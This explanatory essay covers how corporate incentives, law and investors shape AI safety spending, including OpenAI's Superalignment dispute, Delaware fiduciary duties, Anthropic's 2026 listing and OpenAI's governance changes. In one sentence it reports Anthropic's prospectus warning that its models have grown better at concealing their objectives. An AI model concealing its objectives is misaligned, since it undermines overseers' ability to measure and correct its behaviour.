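In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

Ten months later, the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in reply that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was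 integrating the team's members into its wider research.

The wording of the promise made it hard to check. It contained no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team little in the first year and still kept the promise by 2027. It also covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity later grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI's public replies to the criticism did not include figures showing how much the team had received.

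The reported refusals fit the capability trap, since a late product is much easier to notice than a research result that never arrived. But the company's leaders may also have deliberately changed their priorities. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with them about priorities, and the other team leader, Ilya Sutskever, had taken part in the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. If the change was deliberate, better management of deadlines would not have saved the team's budget.

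Outsiders know little more about safety teams' resources today. Frontier developers don't regularly publish how much computing power these teams receive. Some companies moved staff to security after the incidents of 2026, but outsiders can't tell from this how much work on other risks the companies gave up. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that AI firms largely seem to be putting off the problem of catastrophic risk until they face it. It draws partly on press reports, including a July 2024 Washington Post article in which employees said that OpenAI had failed the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. Employees who talk to journalists may be unusually unhappy, but outsiders have to rely heavily on their accounts until companies publish figures.

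### Why some risks get more attention than others

Companies also have to divide their safety spending among different risks. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for safety topics in the technical documents that seven leading developers published between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination, harmful content, factual errors and malicious use appeared regularly. Addiction and deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising because AI does the task, received far less attention. The paper found a similar gap in academic research, where only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 were on threats to mental health or thinking skills.

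Preventive work may lose out for five connected reasons. Companies work on risks that regulation covers, because breaking the law can lead to fines or even exclusion from a market. Commercial incentives favour work that makes customers trust the product and feel comfortable using it. Tangible risks also get more attention. A tester can recognise a violent image at once, but would have to follow a user through many conversations to detect a growing dependence on a chatbot. Researchers and companies prefer problems on which they can make quick progress. Finally, academics tend to follow the industry's agenda, since the industry has most of the money, computing power and talent.

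In the firm's calculation, regulation and customer trust raise s, the firm's share of the harm. When a risk is tangible, it is easier to show that the work reduces it, which matters in companies that demand proof before they act. Quick progress keeps C low. Addiction scores poorly on all of these factors, and a developer that encouraged users to spend less time with its chatbot might also lose revenue.

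Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that their list of five reasons is incomplete and rests heavily on their own perception. Their keyword search shows which risks companies mention, but a company may mention a risk without doing much about it, or study one without publishing anything. The reasons are also broad enough to explain almost any pattern after the fact.

Chalkidis and Søgaard found that cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats gained attention over the last two years, which is harder to explain by commercial incentives. Few people choose a chatbot because it refuses to help make a virus, and the laboratory trial in Massachusetts showed how slow and expensive it is to study that risk properly. Companies may have expected regulation or feared a scandal, but their own staff's concern could also have contributed.

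### What companies with strong safety cultures do differently

Some companies have escaped the capability trap, so competition and deadlines do not make it unavoidable. In the early 1990s, a team at the chemicals company Du Pont found that the company's plants spent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders but had more downtime. Cost cutting had reduced planned maintenance, which led to more breakdowns and expensive emergency repairs.

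The team turned its analysis into a game in which staff ran a simulated plant. Players who increased planned maintenance saw costs rise and output fall at first, but both later improved. According to Repenning and Sterman, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Plants were not randomly assigned to the programme, so those that adopted it may have had keener managers to begin with.

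A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers continued because the game had prepared them for a period of worse results. Pumps eventually ran for 58 months between failures instead of 12, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their previous level.

One team at the refinery stopped butane waste that was costing $1.5 million a year. The repair took two weeks and cost $5,000. Team members had known how to do it for eight years but believed they had no time or resources for improvements. AI developers may have similar opportunities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and calls for stronger incentives to use them.

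The successful companies in Repenning and Sterman's study often spent the time they saved on further improvement, so that managers could not simply raise the output target. An AI developer could similarly reserve staff and computing power that product teams cannot claim before a launch. The Superalignment case suggests that the company would also need to set a schedule and publish figures, or outsiders could not tell whether it had kept those resources in reserve.

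Rasmussen's main advice was to show people where the boundary of safe operation lies and let them practise working near it. He thought that only widening the safety margin often fails, because people adapt to the extra margin and use it up. For an AI developer, a visible boundary might be a test result that automatically stops a release. The stopping rule would have to be specific enough that a team under pressure could not reinterpret it just before a launch.

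Staff also need a safe way to report hazards. *Unsafe at any AUC* points to aviation and medicine, where protected reporting systems reduce the personal risk of speaking up and help ensure that the organisation acts on reports. AI companies may hesitate to copy these systems, partly because a written risk analysis can create legal risk. Reporting is also little use if nobody can act on it. Participants in a workshop organised by Rakova and colleagues recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a product. Many of the staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues wanted companies to require ethics work early in a product's design.

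These practices take continuous effort. Rasmussen warned that a safety campaign works only as long as it counters the constant pressure for efficiency. At Du Pont, company-wide job cuts limited the maintenance programme even though it was saving money.

The successes at Du Pont and BP also had a financial advantage that much AI safety work lacks. The Lima refinery estimated that its programme created $43 million of value a year at a cost of $320,000, and most of the gain went to the company. If an AI developer spends $10 million preventing a harm that would fall mainly on outsiders, even a well-run programme may have no comparable saving to show investors.

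## What shareholder primacy requires, and how investors' pressure reaches safety decisions

In the invented case, directors who approve the $10 million of testing make shareholders $5 million poorer for the sake of outsiders. Courts rarely punish directors for spending money on safety, although people often assume that company law forbids such a choice. Investors influence safety decisions mainly through the price they will pay for shares, the terms on which they supply capital and the results they expect each quarter.

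### What directors owe shareholders

Most large listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware, as are Anthropic and OpenAI. Directors of Delaware corporations owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders. Many lawyers read the duty of loyalty as requiring shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit. Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 article in the Arizona State Law Journal, that on this reading directors may look after employees, customers or the public only as a way to make shareholders richer in the long term.

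Courts seldom examine whether a particular decision served shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, they do not second-guess informed directors who act in good faith and without a conflict of interest. To hold such directors liable, a shareholder must show that they meant to harm the company, deliberately neglected their duties, or wasted its money in a way no rational person could defend.

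Directors take a bigger risk when they openly reject profit as a goal. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), eBay owned about 28% of Craigslist, a classified advertising site whose two controlling shareholders ran it largely as a community service. To protect that culture, they adopted a "poison pill", a device that dilutes the holding of anyone who buys more shares than the board allows. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck it down. The judge held that directors of a for-profit corporation may not adopt a policy by which they admittedly seek not to increase its value for shareholders. He did not order Craigslist to charge for its mostly free advertisements or otherwise interfere with the ordinary running of the business.

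The duty is strictest when a company is for sale. Under the rule in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors who sell control of a company for cash must seek the highest price they can reasonably get. The sale buys out the shareholders, so the directors cannot justify a lower price by pointing to later gains. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of an ordinary corporation that developed AI would have the same problem if the highest bidder planned to cut the company's safety team.

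### Why shareholders rarely sue over safety spending

Weiss argues that directors of an ordinary corporation can already take safety seriously without breaking the law. Unsafe products bring bad publicity, lawsuits and regulators, so directors can honestly believe that safety is good for business. In the invented case, the testing pays for itself if the firm would bear a fifth of the harm rather than a tenth. Nobody knows that share in advance, so a court would have little basis for disagreeing with directors who believed the higher figure and approved the tests. They would be at legal risk mainly if they recorded in the minutes that they were approving the tests despite expecting them to lose money.

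Investors can also promise in advance not to sue over particular kinds of decision, although the promise cannot cover a deliberate breach of the duty of loyalty. Venture capitalists have a further reason not to sue, because founders would be less willing to make deals with investors known for suing founders. When shareholders in startups do sue, Weiss finds, the dispute is usually about a financing round or a sale, where they can see what they lost.

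That last protection weakened for Anthropic on 19 November 2026, when it went public and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Someone who buys shares through a broker does not need the founders' goodwill, and specialised law firms regularly sue listed companies after their share price falls, usually alleging that the company misled investors. Weiss points out that managers who misrepresent how they balance safety against profit could be committing securities fraud, whatever the company's legal form. A listing therefore gives a developer a reason to describe its safety work accurately, and perhaps also to promise less of it.

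Other lawyers think this account makes the duty sound weaker than it is. Robert Miller, whom Weiss cites for the opposing view, called it absurd in the title of a 2023 article to deny that Delaware directors must serve shareholders. In *Some Preliminary Thoughts About VC Laster's New Delaware Chancery Court Opinion*, Bainbridge (2024) reads a ruling about Meta as confirming that Delaware follows *Dodge v. Ford*. In that 1919 case, Michigan's supreme court held that a company exists primarily for its shareholders' profit and ordered Henry Ford to pay them a dividend. But it let him expand his factories because that was a matter of business judgement.

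In the Meta case, shareholder James McRitchie wanted the directors to consider losses on investors' other shares. He argued that most Meta shareholders also own shares in many other companies, and could lose more on those than they gained on Meta if it raised its profits by damaging public health or the wider economy. The court dismissed his claim in April 2024, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, according to Mondaq's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*.

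Suppose half of the $5 billion harm in the invented case fell on other listed companies, for example because criminals used the model to attack banks, while the developer still bore a tenth. An investor who owned the same small fraction of every listed company would share in 60% of the harm. Across all those companies, the tests would save $30 million in expected losses, three times their cost. The developer's shareholders might therefore be better off if it ran the tests, but its directors' duty to them covers only the $5 million that the developer itself would save.

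Weiss and Bainbridge can both be right, because a legal duty influences people who will never face a lawsuit over it. Directors ask lawyers what they must do, and a cautious lawyer will tell them to justify safety spending by its return to shareholders. They can easily do that for a test that might prevent a scandal next year, but it is much harder for research into a catastrophe, because the company would never pay for most of the damage.

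### When neglecting safety is itself a breach

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but it gives less protection to directors who never considered a danger. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems. They can be liable if they make no such effort or if they consciously ignore the system's warnings. For years shareholders almost never won on this ground, because they had to show bad faith and not just carelessness.

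*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholder suits over a board's failure to oversee safety could at least get past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received worrying test results that never reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food.

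Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for receiving reports on it. They also alleged that after the first crash the directors had treated it mainly as a public relations problem. The judge refused to dismiss the main claims. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

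For a company whose only product is advanced AI, the safety of its models looks as central as the safety of ice cream was to Blue Bell. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has set up a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. Such a committee makes a suit like the one against Blue Bell much harder to bring. It would do so even if it met rarely and asked easy questions, because courts look for a good-faith effort rather than a good result.

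Courts have also been more willing to enforce the duty where the company broke a law. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety regulations. When shareholders sued the directors of the software company SolarWinds over a major hack, the Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company violated any legal requirement on cybersecurity. Directors of an AI developer may therefore face little legal risk over a danger that no law yet covers, though that risk may grow as legislators pass safety rules.

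The duty to monitor does little to raise s, the share of the harm that the firm bears. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so the settlement money went to Boeing and not to the victims' families. The threat of a suit can still make directors ask for information they would rather not have, which helps when warnings from lower down in a company don't reach the board.

### What public benefit corporation law adds

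Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are public benefit corporations. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. This duty allows an AI developer's directors to spend the $10 million and openly give the safety of outsiders as their reason, which the Craigslist ruling makes risky in an ordinary company.

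The same section protects directors who decide the other way. They meet their duties to shareholders and the corporation if their decision was informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that studied the $10 million proposal and rejected it to save money would very probably meet this standard. The law therefore allows directors to give safety more weight but does little to make them do so.

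In July 2026, a Delaware court relied on this protection in a case about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower urgently needed cash, and two lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their combined stake from 25.5% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, complaining that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies To PBCs*, the judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to maximise value for shareholders in a sale of control. He dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had not overcome the protection in section 365. A developer with this legal form could therefore probably choose a careful buyer over a reckless one who offered more, although the judge left open how closely courts should examine such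 a choice.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to the people the company affects, so someone harmed by a model could not bring such a suit. Section 367 also excludes small shareholders. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion. Since the listing, a group with roughly 24,000 shares, worth about $2 million at that price, has been able to sue, and a few wealthy people who worry about AI could buy that many. They would still have to prove that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or acted absurdly. Weiss found no reported case in Delaware in which shareholders had tried to enforce a company's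 public benefit.

Public benefit corporations must also report to their shareholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress towards them. No law requires an independent audit, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* points out. On paper, OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute by requiring the board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security.

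### The bills that arrive whether or not a model is ready

If the law leaves directors this much freedom, investors' influence must have another source. Weiss argues that whoever supplies a startup's money, computing power or knowledge can sway its board without holding a seat. Even directors who care only about the public may give in to a supplier if the company would otherwise fail.

Anthropic shows how large this dependence can become. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so at that rate the next year's commitments would use up all of Anthropic's revenue before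 it paid any staff. It could get through a bad year, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and the listing has brought in about $79 billion more. But the full commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic can meet them comfortably only if it keeps growing fast.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default, because customers mostly pay according to use while much of its infrastructure costs the same regardless, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. This makes waiting for a safety test more expensive, because the bills continue during the delay. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic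 AI risks to humanity*.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing and also develop competing models, as does SpaceXAI. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Their shares carry no votes, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but they can have influence without them. Anthropic acknowledges that a cloud provider could favour its own models in pricing or in access to computing power. Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the listing.

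There is no public evidence that a supplier has pressed Anthropic to shorten a safety test. Suppliers also have reasons not to. A disaster could wipe out a $100 billion stake, and some cloud contracts require Anthropic to pay "regardless of actual usage", so those suppliers would still collect their fees if a model were delayed. The pressure probably comes more from the contracts than from suppliers' demands, because the contracts commit Anthropic to growth before anyone knows how long its future models will take to test.

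### The share price and the next quarter

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. That was 22 times annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Trading opened at $111.50, raising the value to around $2 trillion. Buyers at these prices are paying mostly for future sales, so news of a long delay could reduce Anthropic's market value by far more than the delay itself would cost.

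Employees who hold shares lose money when the share price falls. Anthropic's seven co-founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, which weakens their own financial interest in the price but not their employees'. A lower price also makes it more expensive for a company to raise money or pay people in shares.

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote the founders and a trust that elects most of the board, so they can do little about a decision they dislike except sell. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors might pay less for a company with a legal duty to the public. There was little sign of this when Anthropic listed. It priced its shares above its announced range, and they opened 34% higher, though nobody can know what shares in an ordinary corporation with the same business would have sold for.

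A listed company also has to report its results every quarter, and its managers try to meet the forecasts that analysts publish. A month's delay would affect those results much more than the $10 million testing programme, which is too small to matter here. If most costs are fixed, losing the $280 million in sales estimated earlier would have cut Anthropic's $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 by more than a quarter. It would have increased the company's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter by about half. Managers who want to satisfy analysts therefore have a strong reason to avoid waiting for test results, but little reason to cut the testing budget.

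### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Axios had expected OpenAI to publish a prospectus before Anthropic priced its shares, but OpenAI does not appear to have done so by then. Google and Meta have been listed for many years, and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, listed in June.

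Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages on risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure whether they behave as intended. It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst incidents.

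Several passages in Anthropic's IPO filing concern the conflict between safety and speed. New models could develop so quickly that the company would not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some abilities may be discovered only after release, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", according to a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic warned shareholders that its board may not resolve conflicts of interest in their favour. It also said it could not assure the public that it would achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

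These warnings are weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave. Lawyers write risk factors broadly so that shareholders cannot later claim the company hid something, and the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a great many. The warnings are better evidence of the pressures Anthropic thinks it faces.

On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic intends to have its models help build their successors and believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. However, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure.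 If thezvi's reading is correct, the two positions would conflict as soon as a rival released a stronger model while Anthropic was still testing its own. Investors would probably struggle to hold Amodei to his promise in court, since judges usually treat such general assurances as too vague to support a fraud claim.

### What investors' pressure did to safety elsewhere

Anthropic has not been a listed company long enough to show how quarterly targets affect its testing, but older industries have better data. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used American workplace injury records to compare companies that had met or narrowly beaten analysts' profit forecasts with companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. A company that only just reaches its target is more likely to have strained to do so. About one employee in 24 suffered an injury or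 illness in a year at the companies that met or narrowly beat forecasts, against one in 27 at the others, a rate about 12% higher.

The companies that narrowly met analysts' forecasts also gave their employees more work and cut discretionary spending, which includes safety training and maintenance. This resembles the capability trap that Repenning and Sterman described, with the forecast as the target. The companies' results were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

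Private equity is another way owners put pressure on managers. Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit several years later. Even so, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workplace injury rates fell by roughly 11% to 15% after private equity firms bought listed American companies, and that the improvement lasted. They followed individual workplaces before and after the purchase and compared them with similar workplaces under other owners.

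In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in nursing homes. They used records of patients whose stays were covered by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Homes owned by private equity firms took in healthier patients, so simply comparing death rates would mislead. The researchers instead relied on people's tendency to choose a nearby home. Whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm is largely luck, so it works a little like random assignment. Using this method, they found that going to a private equity-owned home raised a patient's risk of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by 11%. These homes also cut nursing staff and complied less well with standards of care.

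The results for listed companies are consistent with each other. If quarterly forecasts push managers to neglect safety, an owner who takes the company off the stock market removes that pressure and can wait several years for an investment in safety to pay off. In the firm's calculation, the buyout raises d, the weight managers give to future losses.

Nursing homes differ from other employers mainly in how much of the cost of harm they bear. An employer pays for many of its workers' injuries through insurance premiums, lost working time and the cost of replacing people, so an owner who wants higher profits will try to reduce injuries. Caskey and Ozel's results support this, since the link between profit targets and injuries was stronger where insurance premiums depended less on a company's injury record. A nursing home bears much less of the cost of the harm caused by having too few nurses.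 Medicare pays for the stay regardless of staffing, frail patients can rarely judge the quality of care or move elsewhere, and families often cannot tell whether a death was avoidable. An owner who wants higher profits can therefore raise them by cutting staff.

AI developers can cause both kinds of harm. Investors who want growth will probably favour work that prevents the mistakes business customers notice. But where victims cannot easily trace a harm to a developer, as with losses from a cyberattack, stronger pressure for profit is likely to have the same effect as it did in the nursing homes.

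The three studies also measured injuries and deaths that occur every year, which owners can observe before they sell the company. That much patience helps less with rare disasters. If neglect creates a 2% chance of a disaster each year, an owner who sells after five years has about a 90% chance of selling before one happens.

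## Whether mission-driven company structures withstand the pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic both expected investors to press for profit, and each gave people who own no shares in it power over its board. Directors who answer to such people could approve the $10 million of tests in the invented case without fearing removal, even though shareholders would be $5 million worse off. The results so far are mixed. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, staff and investors forced it to reinstate him within five days. OpenAI later planned to end its nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan after critics appealed to two state attorneys general.

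### How a company loses its social commitments

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) proposed the idea of amoral drift, the tendency of a company to shed its social commitments under market pressure, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They assume that shareholders care about other people, so greed alone does not explain the drift. They also reject the view that a company should earn as much as it can and let its shareholders repair the damage with their own money, because repair often costs more than prevention. For example, not burning coal is cheaper than removing the pollution from the air.

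The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) sets out an argument about takeovers. A bidder sees that a company could earn more by doing something harmful, and offers shareholders more than the current price. Each shareholder weighs the price against the damage and considers how much her own decision will affect the outcome. In a company with many shareholders, her decision will hardly matter, so she doesn't feel responsible and sells.

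A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. A company has a million shares, each worth $100, and a bidder whose plans would do $50 million of harm to outsiders offers $110 a share. A sole owner would gain $10 million by selling, but she would refuse if she cared about a dollar of harm to outsiders even a quarter as much as she cared about a dollar of her own.

Now suppose 10,000 people own 100 shares each. One of them expects the bid to succeed and thinks anyone who refuses will be left with shares worth only $105, under an owner who cares little about small shareholders. Refusing would cost her $500. If her shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing prevents an expected $50 of harm. She therefore sells even if she cares about outsiders as much as about herself. The others do the same, and the harm happens although most of them would have preferred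 to prevent it.

Directors can anticipate a takeover bid, so those who want to keep control of the company adopt the harmful plan themselves. This raises the share price and leaves a bidder unable to offer shareholders more. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise shareholders' returns, so they may adopt such a plan even when there is no bidder.

A founder who wants to protect the company's mission from shareholder pressure can write commitments into its charter, give some shares more votes than others, or appoint a board that shareholders cannot remove. All of these take power away from ordinary shareholders. Hart and Zingales also suggest letting shareholders vote on company policy. A shareholder with 100 shares loses no money by voting against a harmful plan if she is outvoted, so she can vote her conscience.

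This theory about incentives doesn't estimate how many companies drift or how fast. In an earlier draft, *Should a Company Pursue Shareholder Value?* (2016), Hart and Zingales wrote only that there "may be a tendency" for public companies to behave less ethically over time. Some shareholders have since pushed against this tendency. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales describe a dramatic increase in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, including some for measures that might lower a company's market value.

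### Why staff and suppliers can matter more than shareholders

The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to guard against the wrong people, since neither company had scattered public shareholders at the time. It predicts that the pressure will come from "superstakeholders", meaning indispensable employees and suppliers with large stakes in the company's future profits. Unlike a shareholder, who can sell her shares if she is unhappy, a superstakeholder can bring the company to a halt.

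Startups create superstakeholders because they are short of cash. An AI startup needs researchers and computing power, which are scarce and expensive, and banks rarely lend to a company with such uncertain prospects. The startup therefore pays partly in shares.

Owning shares changes what employees and suppliers want from the company. An engineer on a fixed salary usually prefers a cautious employer, because she could lose her job if a gamble fails and earns nothing extra if it succeeds. Once she owns shares, she gains a great deal if the gamble succeeds. If it fails, she can easily find another job, since AI companies compete fiercely for people like her. A supplier that takes shares instead of cash also becomes more willing to see the company take risks.

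In February 2024, OpenAI staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and much of the investment reportedly came as credits for Microsoft's cloud service. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

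The Harvard chapter may underrate how often staff use this power to press for caution rather than growth. Researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Weiss notes that press reports attributed their departure to concern about how OpenAI was balancing safety against profit. Whether scarce employees press for caution or growth depends partly on whom the company hired and how much of their wealth is in its shares.

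### OpenAI's nonprofit board and capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with $1 billion in promised donations. Its directors had a legal duty to pursue its charitable purpose of developing AI for the public's benefit. It had no shareholders who could sue them or vote them out. Normally, only fellow directors or a state attorney general could take them to court for neglecting that purpose.

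By 2019, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. They created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees, while the nonprofit's board kept full control. A majority of the directors had to hold no stake. OpenAI also capped what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. Microsoft could receive up to 20 times the $1 billion it invested in 2019, according to press reports that Weiss cites.

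On paper, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit could block any release, contract or sale, but only if it knew about the decision in time. Helen Toner, then a director, later said the board learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft announced that he would lead a new AI team there and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. Almost every employee signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Outside investors considered valuing their stakes at zero, which put a planned sale of employees' shares at risk. Five days after dismissing him, the board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted for his removal lost their seats.

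As far as outsiders can tell, nobody had the legal power to force this on the board. It could have refused and let the staff leave. Weiss uses an example to explain why even directors who cared only about the public might give in. He scores a product by its benefit to society minus its harm, and a safety feature would add 10 points. The company needs money from an investor, who threatens to let it fail unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature.

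| Score without the feature | Score with the feature | What the directors do under pressure | Cost of the pressure to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | Release without the feature | 10 |
| −5 | 5 | Let the company fail | 5 |
| −15 | −5 | Let the company fail | 0 |

In the first row, the directors give in because a somewhat less safe product still does more good than no product. In the second, they refuse, but society loses a worthwhile product. Only directors who refused to accept any avoidable risk would resist in every case, and they would also deprive the public of many useful products. Weiss concludes that outsiders learn little from knowing who formally controls a company unless they also know whose departure it could not survive.

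OpenAI's directors may have reinstated Sam Altman because most of the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft if they had refused, and the nonprofit would have had no say there. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said the board had dismissed him to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, but by then the mission depended on people who were about to leave.

The episode is weaker evidence for amoral drift than it may seem. The board was not blocking a dangerous release, and it never gave staff a detailed account of its reasons. Some employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board had behaved badly, rather than to protect their shares. The Harvard chapter says it can only speculate about motives. Whatever the motives, the episode shows that staff and a supplier together could overrule a board that had every formal power.

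### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would give up full control and receive shares in the corporation. Reuters reported that a $6.6 billion funding round was conditional on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap on investors' profits within two years.

In February 2025, Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now owned a competitor, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman rejected the offer. The takeover argument fails here because a nonprofit has no shareholders, so Musk could not bypass the board by buying shares from them. The Harvard chapter points out that his bid might still have raised the price that the for-profit arm would have to pay the nonprofit for its independence.

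The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, were best placed to stop its plan to end nonprofit control, because both oversee charities. In April 2025, a group that included three Nobel laureates published a letter asking them to block it. The following month, OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit kept control. The company completed the restructuring in October, and the two attorneys general then said they would not object.

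They had attached conditions, which Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The conditions also include the charter's rule that those directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A committee of the foundation can require extra precautions or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a board member. OpenAI must also give Jennings's office advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

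The power to halt a release is more direct than anything in ordinary company law, but the people who hold it are close to the people they supervise. Within a year of the restructuring, the foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. The foundation had eight directors in February 2026, including Altman, so six of them could sit on both boards without breaking this rule. OpenAI does not routinely publish the committee's decisions, so outsiders may never learn whether the committee has overruled management.

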